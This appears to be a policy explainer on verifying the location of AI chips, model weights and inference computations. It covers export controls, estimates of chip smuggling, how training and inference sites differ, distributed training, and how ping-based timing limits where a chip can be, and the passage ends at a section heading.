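# Verifying where AI chips and model weights are when inference runs at many sites

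## What does it mean to verify where AI chips and model weights are?

In AI policy, location verification means collecting good enough evidence of where hardware or software is that the party asking does not have to take the owner's word for it. Most of the discussion concerns AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models. These are usually data-centre GPUs, very often from the American company Nvidia. The same problem arises for the models, which are files, and for the individual computations that the chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, "typically by detecting violations". This definition requires evidence that increases confidence, which can fall well short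 of proof.

To train a large AI model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through many chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts well. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Training the largest models requires a training cluster, a large group of tightly connected chips, but inference can happen at any site where chips have the weights loaded. A company with many users keeps many working copies of the model, called replicas, in different places. The operator is the company that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that wants evidence about them, such as a regulator, chipmaker, auditor or customer.

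### Chip, weights, computation

Suppose a company keeps copies of its model's weights on a server in Malaysia, a server in Virginia and a storage system in Ireland. A user in Kuala Lumpur types a question while the Malaysian server is busy, so the company's software passes the request to Virginia, and the chips there compute the answer.

The Malaysian server's chip is in Malaysia, copies of the weights are in Malaysia, Virginia and Ireland, and the computation happened in Virginia. Even a perfect tracker on the Malaysian chip would not reveal the copy in Ireland or show that the user's question had left the country. Only proof of where the computation happened also helps locate chips and weights. Chips need the weights in memory to compute an answer, so proof that the answer was computed in Virginia also proves that there were working chips and a copy of the weights there at that moment.

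Something close to this has apparently happened. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models back to China. Because the chips didn't move, an export officer who knew only their locations would not have detected this.

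American export law has begun to treat where chips go and whom they serve as separate matters. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the office sees a high risk of diversion, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule also requires a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A law firm's client note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), points out that "linked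 data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit, are counted together towards the threshold.

Export controls on model weights, by contrast, have loosened. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The bureau never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for weights.

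No location check can show whom a chip serves. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. At the same coordinates, the GPU could be running regional cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China.

### Why the three behave differently

A chip is a physical object, so it is in only one place at a time. Moving it abroad usually takes days, because someone has to unplug the server, crate it and ship it. A location check therefore stays accurate for a while. For example, a verifier who finds a chip in Malaysia on Monday morning can be fairly sure it is still there that afternoon.

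Weights are data. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under 15 minutes. "Moving" weights to another site means copying them there, and the original stays in place unless the operator deletes it.

A computation happens at some place and is over in seconds or minutes. An inspector can't observe it the next day, so evidence of it has to be collected while it runs or come from records that somebody kept.

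### "It is here" and "it is nowhere else"

These differences matter most when the verifier wants to know where something is *not*. Evidence of presence supports the claim "it is here", but most verifiers want evidence of absence, which supports claims like "it is nowhere else" or "there are none in that country". For example, an American official checking that a chip is in Malaysia mainly wants to know that it is not in China.

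Showing that an identified chip is in one place also shows that it is nowhere else, so a chip verified to be in Malaysia is not in China. This is the main reason chips are the tractable part of the problem. Verifying the location of all chips is harder because the verifier needs a complete list of them. A chip registry, which records who holds each chip and at which declared site, would supply that list. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends combining location checks with such a registry. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. Their scheme locates each chip once, early on, and then keeps it under observation.

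With model weights, however, a verifier can prove that one copy is in Ireland without learning anything about how many other copies exist.

A verifier may also look for chips and fail to find them. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts how Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later reported that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many chips those warehouses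 held. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

The audit failed to confirm that 50,000 chips were in Southeast Asia, but that is not evidence that they were in China. A count would miss chips in an unvisited warehouse just as it would miss chips in Shenzhen. The two sides can still argue about the result a year later, which shows the limits of a one-off count.

### Who asks, and how precisely

Export-control agencies need to know which country a chip is in. A method with an error of several hundred kilometres can tell Malaysia from China, even if it cannot tell Malaysia from Singapore. IAPS concedes that delay-based checks, which infer distance from signal travel time, are much less precise than GPS, but finds them precise enough for this purpose and harder to falsify. It estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The Tech Policy Press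 article, by contrast, calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale because chips sit inside devices inside servers, in facilities that are often opaque. The two claims are partly about different things, because an agency that wants to know the country does not need a live position for every chip.

The agencies also need something they can act on. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, about a CSET study of the available methods. The study's criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to the study, only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to trusted servers, currently meet them.

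Some customers are bound by data-residency rules, set by law or contract, that require them to keep certain data, and sometimes to process it, within a country or a region such as the European Union. A hospital under these rules wants to know where its patients' records are stored and processed. It has little reason to mind a copy of the weights in Virginia, as long as its own requests never go there.

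Parties to an agreement limiting AI development would need to know which facility holds the chips. Knowing only the country would be useless, since the country itself is the suspected violator. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, chiefly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Scher and Thiergart also expect that methods for training across many sites could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together, so even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. On-chip checks that reveal only a general location have a diplomatic advantage because they do not require physical access to the chips, but anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

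Finally, developers guarding against theft of their weights need to know which machine holds them, because a thief could copy the weights from an approved server to a laptop in the same building without changing the country or the facility. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of chip location under "verification" and the prevention of model theft under "security". This split is sensible because nobody expects to find every stolen copy, so the effort goes into preventing the first one from getting out. Scher and Thiergart apply the same idea to agreements between states. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

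### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Most of the present interest comes from export control. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to Grunewald, Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of this. In his written testimony (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he mentions Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggling, and concedes that no company can stop smuggling on its own.

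The most detailed public estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

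The group estimated the number in two ways. On the export side, it listed the public allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of that computing power, and both are uncertain. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, which involves Megaspeed, the model includes the possibility that no chips reached China. Epoch AI then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and authorities detect about 25% of all smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80% (60% in a footnote). It chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

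On the Chinese market side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The export side gave a median of 530,000 and the market side 700,000. Averaging the two estimates narrowed the interval, but the result may be somewhat too narrow. Averaging cancels errors only to the extent that they are independent, and both estimates draw on investigative journalism, in a few cases on the same stories.

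Other estimates partly agree. An earlier model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which appeared with *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that model and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. The market side of Epoch AI's estimate also takes its vendor numbers from Grunewald and Fist, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three teams had worked independently. A location check has to find physical chips, and Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 466,000 of them because many are newer and more powerful than an H100.

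Customs records give a rougher but more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A gap of that size is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trade statistics can disagree for more ordinary reasons. Counts limited to documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026) used trade data and Chinese government records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, and considers its findings almost certainly an understatement. By contrast, Grunewald cites a press report, based on two people who know a Megaspeed executive, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would exceed the total number of chips on Epoch AI's list of allegations, and nobody has established how much the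 two overlap.

Feldgoise compares the trade to an iceberg. The total is twice what investigators can see if half of the trade is hidden, and ten times as much if nine tenths is. Location checks are meant to uncover the hidden part by flagging chips that are not where they should be. This would give investigators leads that do not depend on an informant or a reporter. The proposed Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory.

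All these figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and use over the internet. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. A location check might catch the smuggled chips, but a chip rented in Malaysia would pass because it is where its owner says it is.

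## How is AI computing divided between training clusters and inference sites, and how firm is the division?

Companies train the largest AI models at a few enormous campuses and run finished models at a much larger number of sites, many of them small. This division is roughly accurate for the buildings but less reliable for what the chips inside are doing, because most AI chips can do both jobs and companies switch them from one to the other.

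### The largest sites

As of November 2026, the AI data centre with the most computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, based on satellite images and building permits. The table gives the estimates for the four largest sites and, for comparison, those in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) for one of the largest sites in China. IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling.

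| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 but 18% of its electrical power, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. An observer who could see only Horinger's power supply would therefore overestimate its computing power, relative to Colossus 2, by a factor of about 2.5.

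The numbers are approximate and go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI does not sort these sites into training clusters and inference sites. Any of them may run experiments, train models or serve users, and several customers can share one campus. A site with a million H100-equivalents is big enough to train a very large model, but its size doesn't show that anyone is training one there.

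### How many sites serve models?

Counting the sites that serve models is much harder. Epoch AI's database covers 96 AI data centres, and American ones generally need a planned IT power of at least 100 megawatts to be included. Smaller sites are harder to find, and Epoch AI warns that together they may use a lot of power. In September 2026, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put their share of the world's AI computing power at 44%, with the other 56% at sites outside the database.

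This leaves the number of sites very uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If 56% of those are at sites outside the database, that is about 7 million, enough to fill about 150 sites of 50,000 chips each or 7,000 sites of 1,000. A list of cloud companies' regions would not give the number of sites either, since one region can contain several data centres, and not all of them have AI chips.

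The developer of an open model may not know the number either, because anyone can download the weights and serve the model. In the commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick et al. (2026) count at least 16 companies based outside China that offer the latest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Each company may use several sites.

Even developers that keep their weights private often serve them through other companies. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets more than 40% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each, so outsiders can't use its accounts to estimate even roughly how much of the serving happens in each company's data centres.

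### How much of the computing is inference?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 paid for serving customers.

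Estimates for the whole market give inference a larger share. The news site AlgeriaTech reports an estimate from the consultancy Deloitte that the split was about even in 2025, and a projection that inference would take about two thirds in 2026. The analyst firm Futurum Group (2026) finds that spending on inference overtook spending on training in 2025. It puts training's share at 41.4%, or $16.3 billion, which implies a total of about $39 billion. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so Futurum Group must be measuring only part of the market.

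Anthropic's low inference share and the market's high one can both be right. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and many of the other users run models without training a large one.

Research and development also includes more than training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that the run that produces a finished model accounts for less of that spending than the work that comes before it. Most of that earlier work is experiments, many of which need far fewer chips than the final run. A developer could run these smaller experiments at a medium-sized site that looks like any other from outside.

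### Why training gathers chips together

During training, the chips have to keep exchanging data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a common method called data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train at the same time on different portions of the data. Each copy computes changes to its weights, and these changes are then combined so that all the copies start the next step with the same weights. A large model is also too big for one chip, so the chips holding parts of the same copy must pass intermediate results to each other within every step.

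Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the change to each weight takes one byte. Each copy of the model then has a terabyte of changes to share at every step. Sending a terabyte over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes. If the calculations for one step take 20 seconds, the chips would be idle more than 97% of the time.

Training clusters avoid this with very fast internal networks. Google's latest training chip, the TPU 8t, comes in pods of 9,600 chips that share two petabytes of memory, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. The Quantilus company blog post *A New Era of AI Hardware Built for Training and Inference* reports that Google's network can join more than 134,000 of these chips. Such networks work best over short distances, so training chips are placed in the same building or on the same campus.

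Inference doesn't require communication between sites, so a replica of a model in Malaysia can answer a question without exchanging data with a replica in Virginia. An operator can split one request between sites but doesn't have to. To serve more users, it can open another site, copy the weights there and start sending it requests. It may add a site to shorten delays for nearby users, to keep data within a country, or because a small site was the only place with spare electricity.

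### How small can an inference site be?

The weights have to fit in the chips' memory. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte. The server also needs memory to store intermediate results about the text so far in each open conversation, and these grow as the conversation gets longer.

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has just enough memory to hold the weights. An essay on longform.social calculates that the server has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, or 141 per chip. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for conversations. If an average conversation needs four gigabytes, the server can handle 32 at once. Two servers that share one copy of the weights have 1,256 gigabytes left over, enough for 314 conversations. Doubling the hardware therefore increases the number of users almost tenfold, which gives an operator a good reason to use more than the minimum.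 But the minimum is still one server, and storing each weight in half a byte would halve the space the weights need, with some loss of accuracy.

Newer hardware makes this easier. Google's latest inference chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four of them could hold the weights. Nvidia's rack-scale systems join 72 chips in one cabinet. Even if each chip had only the H200's 141 gigabytes, the rack would have about ten terabytes, enough for a model several times larger.

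As software and hardware improve, a site can also do more with the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task using tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, a site could serve the same demand a year later with a little over half the computing power.

At Epoch AI's figure of 1,275 watts of server power per H200, the eight-chip server draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. A satellite could not detect a load that small. The smallest useful inference site is therefore about one ten-thousandth the size of the data centres that Epoch AI tries to track.

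### A hypothetical operator

Companies do not publish enough about their sites for worked examples, so the examples here use an invented operator. It has two training campuses with 100,000 chips each and 200 inference sites with 1,000 chips each. All its chips are H200s in servers of eight, and its model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each.

| | Training campuses | Inference sites |
|---|---|---|
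| Number of sites | 2 | 200 |
| Chips at each site | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Chips in total | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Servers at each site | 12,500 | 125 |
| IT power at each site | about 145 MW | about 1.5 MW |

The operator has 400,000 chips, half for training and half for inference, which is close to OpenAI's division in 2025. It is smaller than any of the five leading developers, for which Epoch AI's median estimates at the end of 2025 ranged from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent. Each training campus is a little larger than Horinger and has about 9% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The campuses would be big enough to be included in Epoch AI's database, but the inference sites would be nearly 70 times too small.

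A verifier looking for this operator's chips has 202 addresses to check. Finding every copy of its weights is a bigger job, because each of the 200 inference sites could run up to 125 replicas, one per server. That is up to 25,000 replicas, not counting copies on disks or at the training campuses.

In the example, a single company owns, runs and uses the chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres, but Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that outside partners will secure and manage the sites. Under arrangements like these, the company that answers a location check may not be the one that decides what the chips do.

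### Training across several sites

The hypothetical operator's two campuses might train two separate models or work together on one. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the data centres were. Kryś and colleagues expect more training runs to be split between sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. They cite projections that the largest training runs will need five gigawatts or more by 2030, almost five times the IT power of New Carlisle.

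Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus of the industry. Its two largest examples are Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, which also handle ordinary cloud work. Quantilus reports that Google's software can treat more than a million chips as a single cluster. Epoch AI usually counts buildings as one data centre only if they are less than about ten kilometres apart, so one training run could span several entries in its database.

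Kryś and colleagues classify training by how many places the chips are in and how many parties contribute them. In centralised training, one party uses chips in one place, as with xAI's Grok 3. In distributed training, one party coordinates chips in several distant places, as with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute chips in many places, with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers and companies trained together over the internet, although they add that no project had yet become fully decentralised. They treat the fourth combination, many parties with chips in one place, as hypothetical.

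Distributed and decentralised training pose very different problems for a verifier, though policy discussions often confuse them. If OpenAI trains a model in four data centres, it has contracts with the owners, an internal plan of the run and staff who can answer questions, so an inspector can ask one company about all four. In a fully decentralised run, nobody could answer for the whole run, and if a few participants dropped out, the others could carry on. Kryś and colleagues worry that governments would struggle to detect such a run or shut it down.

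Both kinds depend on reducing the data that sites exchange. In low-communication methods, each copy of the model trains by itself for many steps before combining its changes with those of the other copies. According to Kryś and colleagues, these methods often reduce communication by a factor of up to 500. In the earlier example, a 13-minute transfer once every 500 steps would add less than two seconds to an average step of 20 seconds. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which makes combining their changes less effective.

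Kryś and colleagues (2025) report that start-ups have trained models with about ten billion weights on chips in different continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models were a hundredth the size of the trillion-weight model and did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size to themselves. Kryś and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to the projects' aim, which was to show that such training was possible rather than to get the best performance. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues more generally that developers could in principle spread large-scale training over many small sites, at extra cost.

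A verifier therefore can't assume that a small site only runs inference, or that a rule for large clusters, such as a registration threshold, will cover all large training runs. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run among several cloud providers so that no part of it is large enough to attract attention. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

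These methods do not reduce the number of chips that training requires. If anything, they increase it. Kryś and colleagues expect that the companies with the most chips will stay ahead and that export controls on chips will remain relevant. If a verifier has located all of the hypothetical operator's 400,000 chips, it has located the ones used for training, even if it can't tell which they are.

### Training that consists partly of inference

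The division gets weaker still in the later stages of training. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing code or proving a theorem, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, because the chips run the current model as they would for a customer, except that the requests come from the developer.

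Most of the data exchanged between sites in this stage can also move slowly. The finished attempts are text, and 100,000 attempts of 10,000 words each come to about six gigabytes. The updated weights are larger, at a terabyte for each inference site every so often, but a site can keep working with slightly old weights until the new ones arrive. Kryś and colleagues consider this later stage of training particularly well suited to chips in separate places.

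The hypothetical operator could therefore use all 200 inference sites for training at night, when fewer customers are awake. It would not have to move any chips, and the weights would already be at the sites. A verifier watching the network might notice new weights arriving more often than usual, but operators also replace weights when they release a new version of a model.

Some developers think the distinction is no longer useful. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* quotes Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's data-centre programme, as saying "Let's stop talking about training versus inference." He said that models should ideally run all the time while they go through sampling and training. That is partly an aspiration, and it comes from someone whose job is to obtain more chips. Still, when asked how OpenAI divides its computing between the two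 uses, Hoeschele chose not to give a figure.

### Chips that change jobs

Whole sites can also change users. Colossus 1, also in Memphis, was for a time the largest AI data centre in the world, and Musk's company used it to train its Grok models. SpaceXAI still owns the site, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. A location check on the chips in Colossus 1 would have given the same result before and after the change of user.

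Smaller changes happen all the time. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that decides which work to run on which chips, across several cloud companies and four chip families. Anthropic says the software took years to develop and keeps costs down. A company with software like this has little reason to reserve a site permanently for one purpose, unless the hardware or a contract forces it to.

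Google has split the latest generation of its AI chips into a training version, the TPU 8t, and an inference version, the TPU 8i. The training version can be connected into very large pods, while the inference version has more memory on each chip. Most of Nvidia's customers use the same chips for both training and inference. If other chipmakers follow Google, a registry that recorded each chip's model would give some indication of its use, but not proof, because a chip designed for inference can still generate the attempts used to train models through reinforcement learning.

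Contracts can fix the division between training and inference more firmly than hardware does. Epoch AI notes that when Amazon, Google or Microsoft serves a developer's model to its own cloud customers, the developer may not control the chips and so may be unable to use them for research. Epoch AI estimates that this arrangement accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Anthropic could presumably choose whether to use the other 90% for research or inference.

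The division is firmest for the first and longest stage of training the largest models, which still needs huge numbers of closely connected chips at one site or a few. A verifier can be fairly confident that one of the hypothetical operator's 1,000-chip inference sites is not carrying out this stage on its own, but much less confident that the site is doing no training at all, or that a 100,000-chip campus is not mostly serving users.

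### Rules about training and computing at inference sites

AI laws have mostly focused on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, a US executive order that is no longer in force, and the UK's emerging code of practice. All three select models for extra scrutiny by how much computing went into training them, and none places any obligation on inference. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American one was 10^26.

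Ansari argues that this misses the growing contribution of inference to a model's capability. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best result. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that uses extra inference. These figures are illustrative, but if the argument is right, large numbers of chips at inference sites deserve some of the attention that training clusters get.

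The paper then classifies 20 ways to govern inference under monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each one is to practical use. Major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial operation. However, the ratings only measure whether the technology exists, and according to the adversary analysis, none of the 20 would be adequate against a state-level operator determined to cheat. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

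The ratings also cover only models on major commercial providers' services. Ansari treats models on consumer hardware, and open models outside those services, as gaps in coverage. These gaps are large for distributed inference, since anyone with a suitable server can run a downloaded model.

Even at large providers, it is harder to know who is using chips for inference than for training. A cloud company that rents out 50,000 chips for a training run has one large customer, probably with a long contract. At an inference site, the same company may handle millions of small requests from thousands of customers, many of them generated by other programs. Ansari points out that proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities were designed for large training customers. Checking individual requests would also reveal much more about what private users are doing.

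### Where the chips are and whom they serve

Chinese companies use rented chips outside China. The chips can be in Malaysia legally, in the data centre where the exporter said they would be, while engineers in Shanghai use them over the internet. Bresnick describes this as a significant gap in export controls, which the Megaspeed scandal exposed. The American rule of November 2026 tries to close the gap with its licence requirement.

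Location checks can help enforce part of such a rule by showing that the chips stayed in the data centre named on the licence. But to find out who rents the chips, an official needs the data centre's contracts and customer records, and possibly the records of a second company that rents the chips and sublets them.

Bresnick's main concern is a different kind of use, in which American companies run Chinese models. The American inference providers Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks serve Chinese models on American chips, and Amazon offers DeepSeek's model through its cloud. A customer in Brazil might use a Chinese model that an American company runs on an American chip in Virginia. Bresnick argues that this spreads Chinese models around the world and brings in revenue for their developers, against the stated aims of American policy. Checking the chip's location would not reveal this use, since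 the chip would be in Virginia whichever model it was running.

If the verifier asks the operator which model a site is running, it is again relying on the operator's word. Ansari lists false claims about a model's identity among the ways a company that serves models could cheat. Network traffic does not reliably identify the model either, because encrypted requests to two different models can look much alike.

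A verifier cannot tell from a chip's location what the chip is computing. Suppose the verifier knows to the metre where each of the hypothetical operator's 400,000 chips is, and all 1,000 chips that belong at an inference site in Malaysia are there. Those chips could be answering questions from Malaysian hospitals with the operator's own model, running DeepSeek's model for a company in Singapore, or producing attempts for the next round of the operator's reinforcement learning.

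## How does timing a signal limit where a chip can be?

Ping-based location verification shows roughly where a chip is, though a verifier is unlikely to know the positions of 400,000 chips to the metre. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply must have come from nearby.

Satellite positioning, an alternative to timing, can locate a GPS receiver to within a few metres. But data-centre walls block the signals, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, and cheap equipment can forge them. IAPS cites one team that forged them for about $200 and another that steered an $80 million yacht off course without the ship's instruments detecting it. IAPS has since suggested using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites as an extra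 check for sites near a border, though the chip's owner would have to install an antenna.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical operator has declared a chip at an inference site in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier has a landmark elsewhere in the city. Under the schemes that IAPS and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describe, a check would go roughly like this:

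1. The server that holds the chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark and identifies the chip.
2. The landmark generates a random number, sends it as a challenge and starts its clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the server sends the signed number back.
4. The landmark stops its clock and checks the signature.
5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.
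6. The verifier compares the result with the site that the operator declared.

The random number has to be new each time. If the operator could predict it, the chip could sign it in advance, and any computer near the landmark could send the reply while the chip was on another continent. The landmark does the timing because the operator controls the chip's server and could set its clock to anything. The signature shows which chip replied, but not how far the reply travelled.

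### From milliseconds to kilometres

The signal has to reach the chip and come back, so it covers the distance at least twice:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2

Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in vacuum. A round-trip time of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip at most 100 km away. This limit holds even if the outward journey is faster than the return, because it depends only on the total time.

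Radio signals travel through air or space at almost the full speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which is faster than signals travel in fibre. An operator with a direct radio link could therefore answer from 140 km away in less than a millisecond and appear to be within 100 km. A cautious verifier assumes the speed of light in vacuum instead of the speed in fibre, because no equipment can exceed it. This raises the limit for a 1-millisecond reply from 100 to 150 km.

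The drawback is that chips are more likely to fail the test even when they are where their owners say they are. Ordinary internet traffic travels well below even the speed of light in fibre, partly because it rarely takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a packet from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expected the vacuum rule to often reject chips that were close to the landmark, perhaps more than half the time.

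How quickly a chip must reply to rule out a forbidden territory depends on how far away that territory is. The nearest place in China likely to have data centres is Hainan, about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. A chip that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12.7 milliseconds must be closer than that, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Kuala Lumpur should normally reply well within that time. IAPS's hardest example is the Polish city of Gdansk, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad.

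A verifier can get tighter limits by measuring how fast signals actually travel over the internet. IAPS recommends a method from Sheng and colleagues (2024), in which the landmarks first ping each other. Since the distances between landmarks are known, the verifier learns how far signals usually travel in a given time. It then draws a curve that about 95% of the measurements fall under and uses that curve instead of the speed of light.

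However, the curve is a statistical limit, and about one measurement in 20 will break it. If these errors were independent, ten such limits would all be correct only about 60% of the time, so the method has to tolerate a few wrong ones. The curve also describes the public internet, so an operator who leased dark fibre, a private cable with no other traffic, could send signals faster than the curve allows, though not faster than light travels in fibre.

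### Why a slow reply proves little

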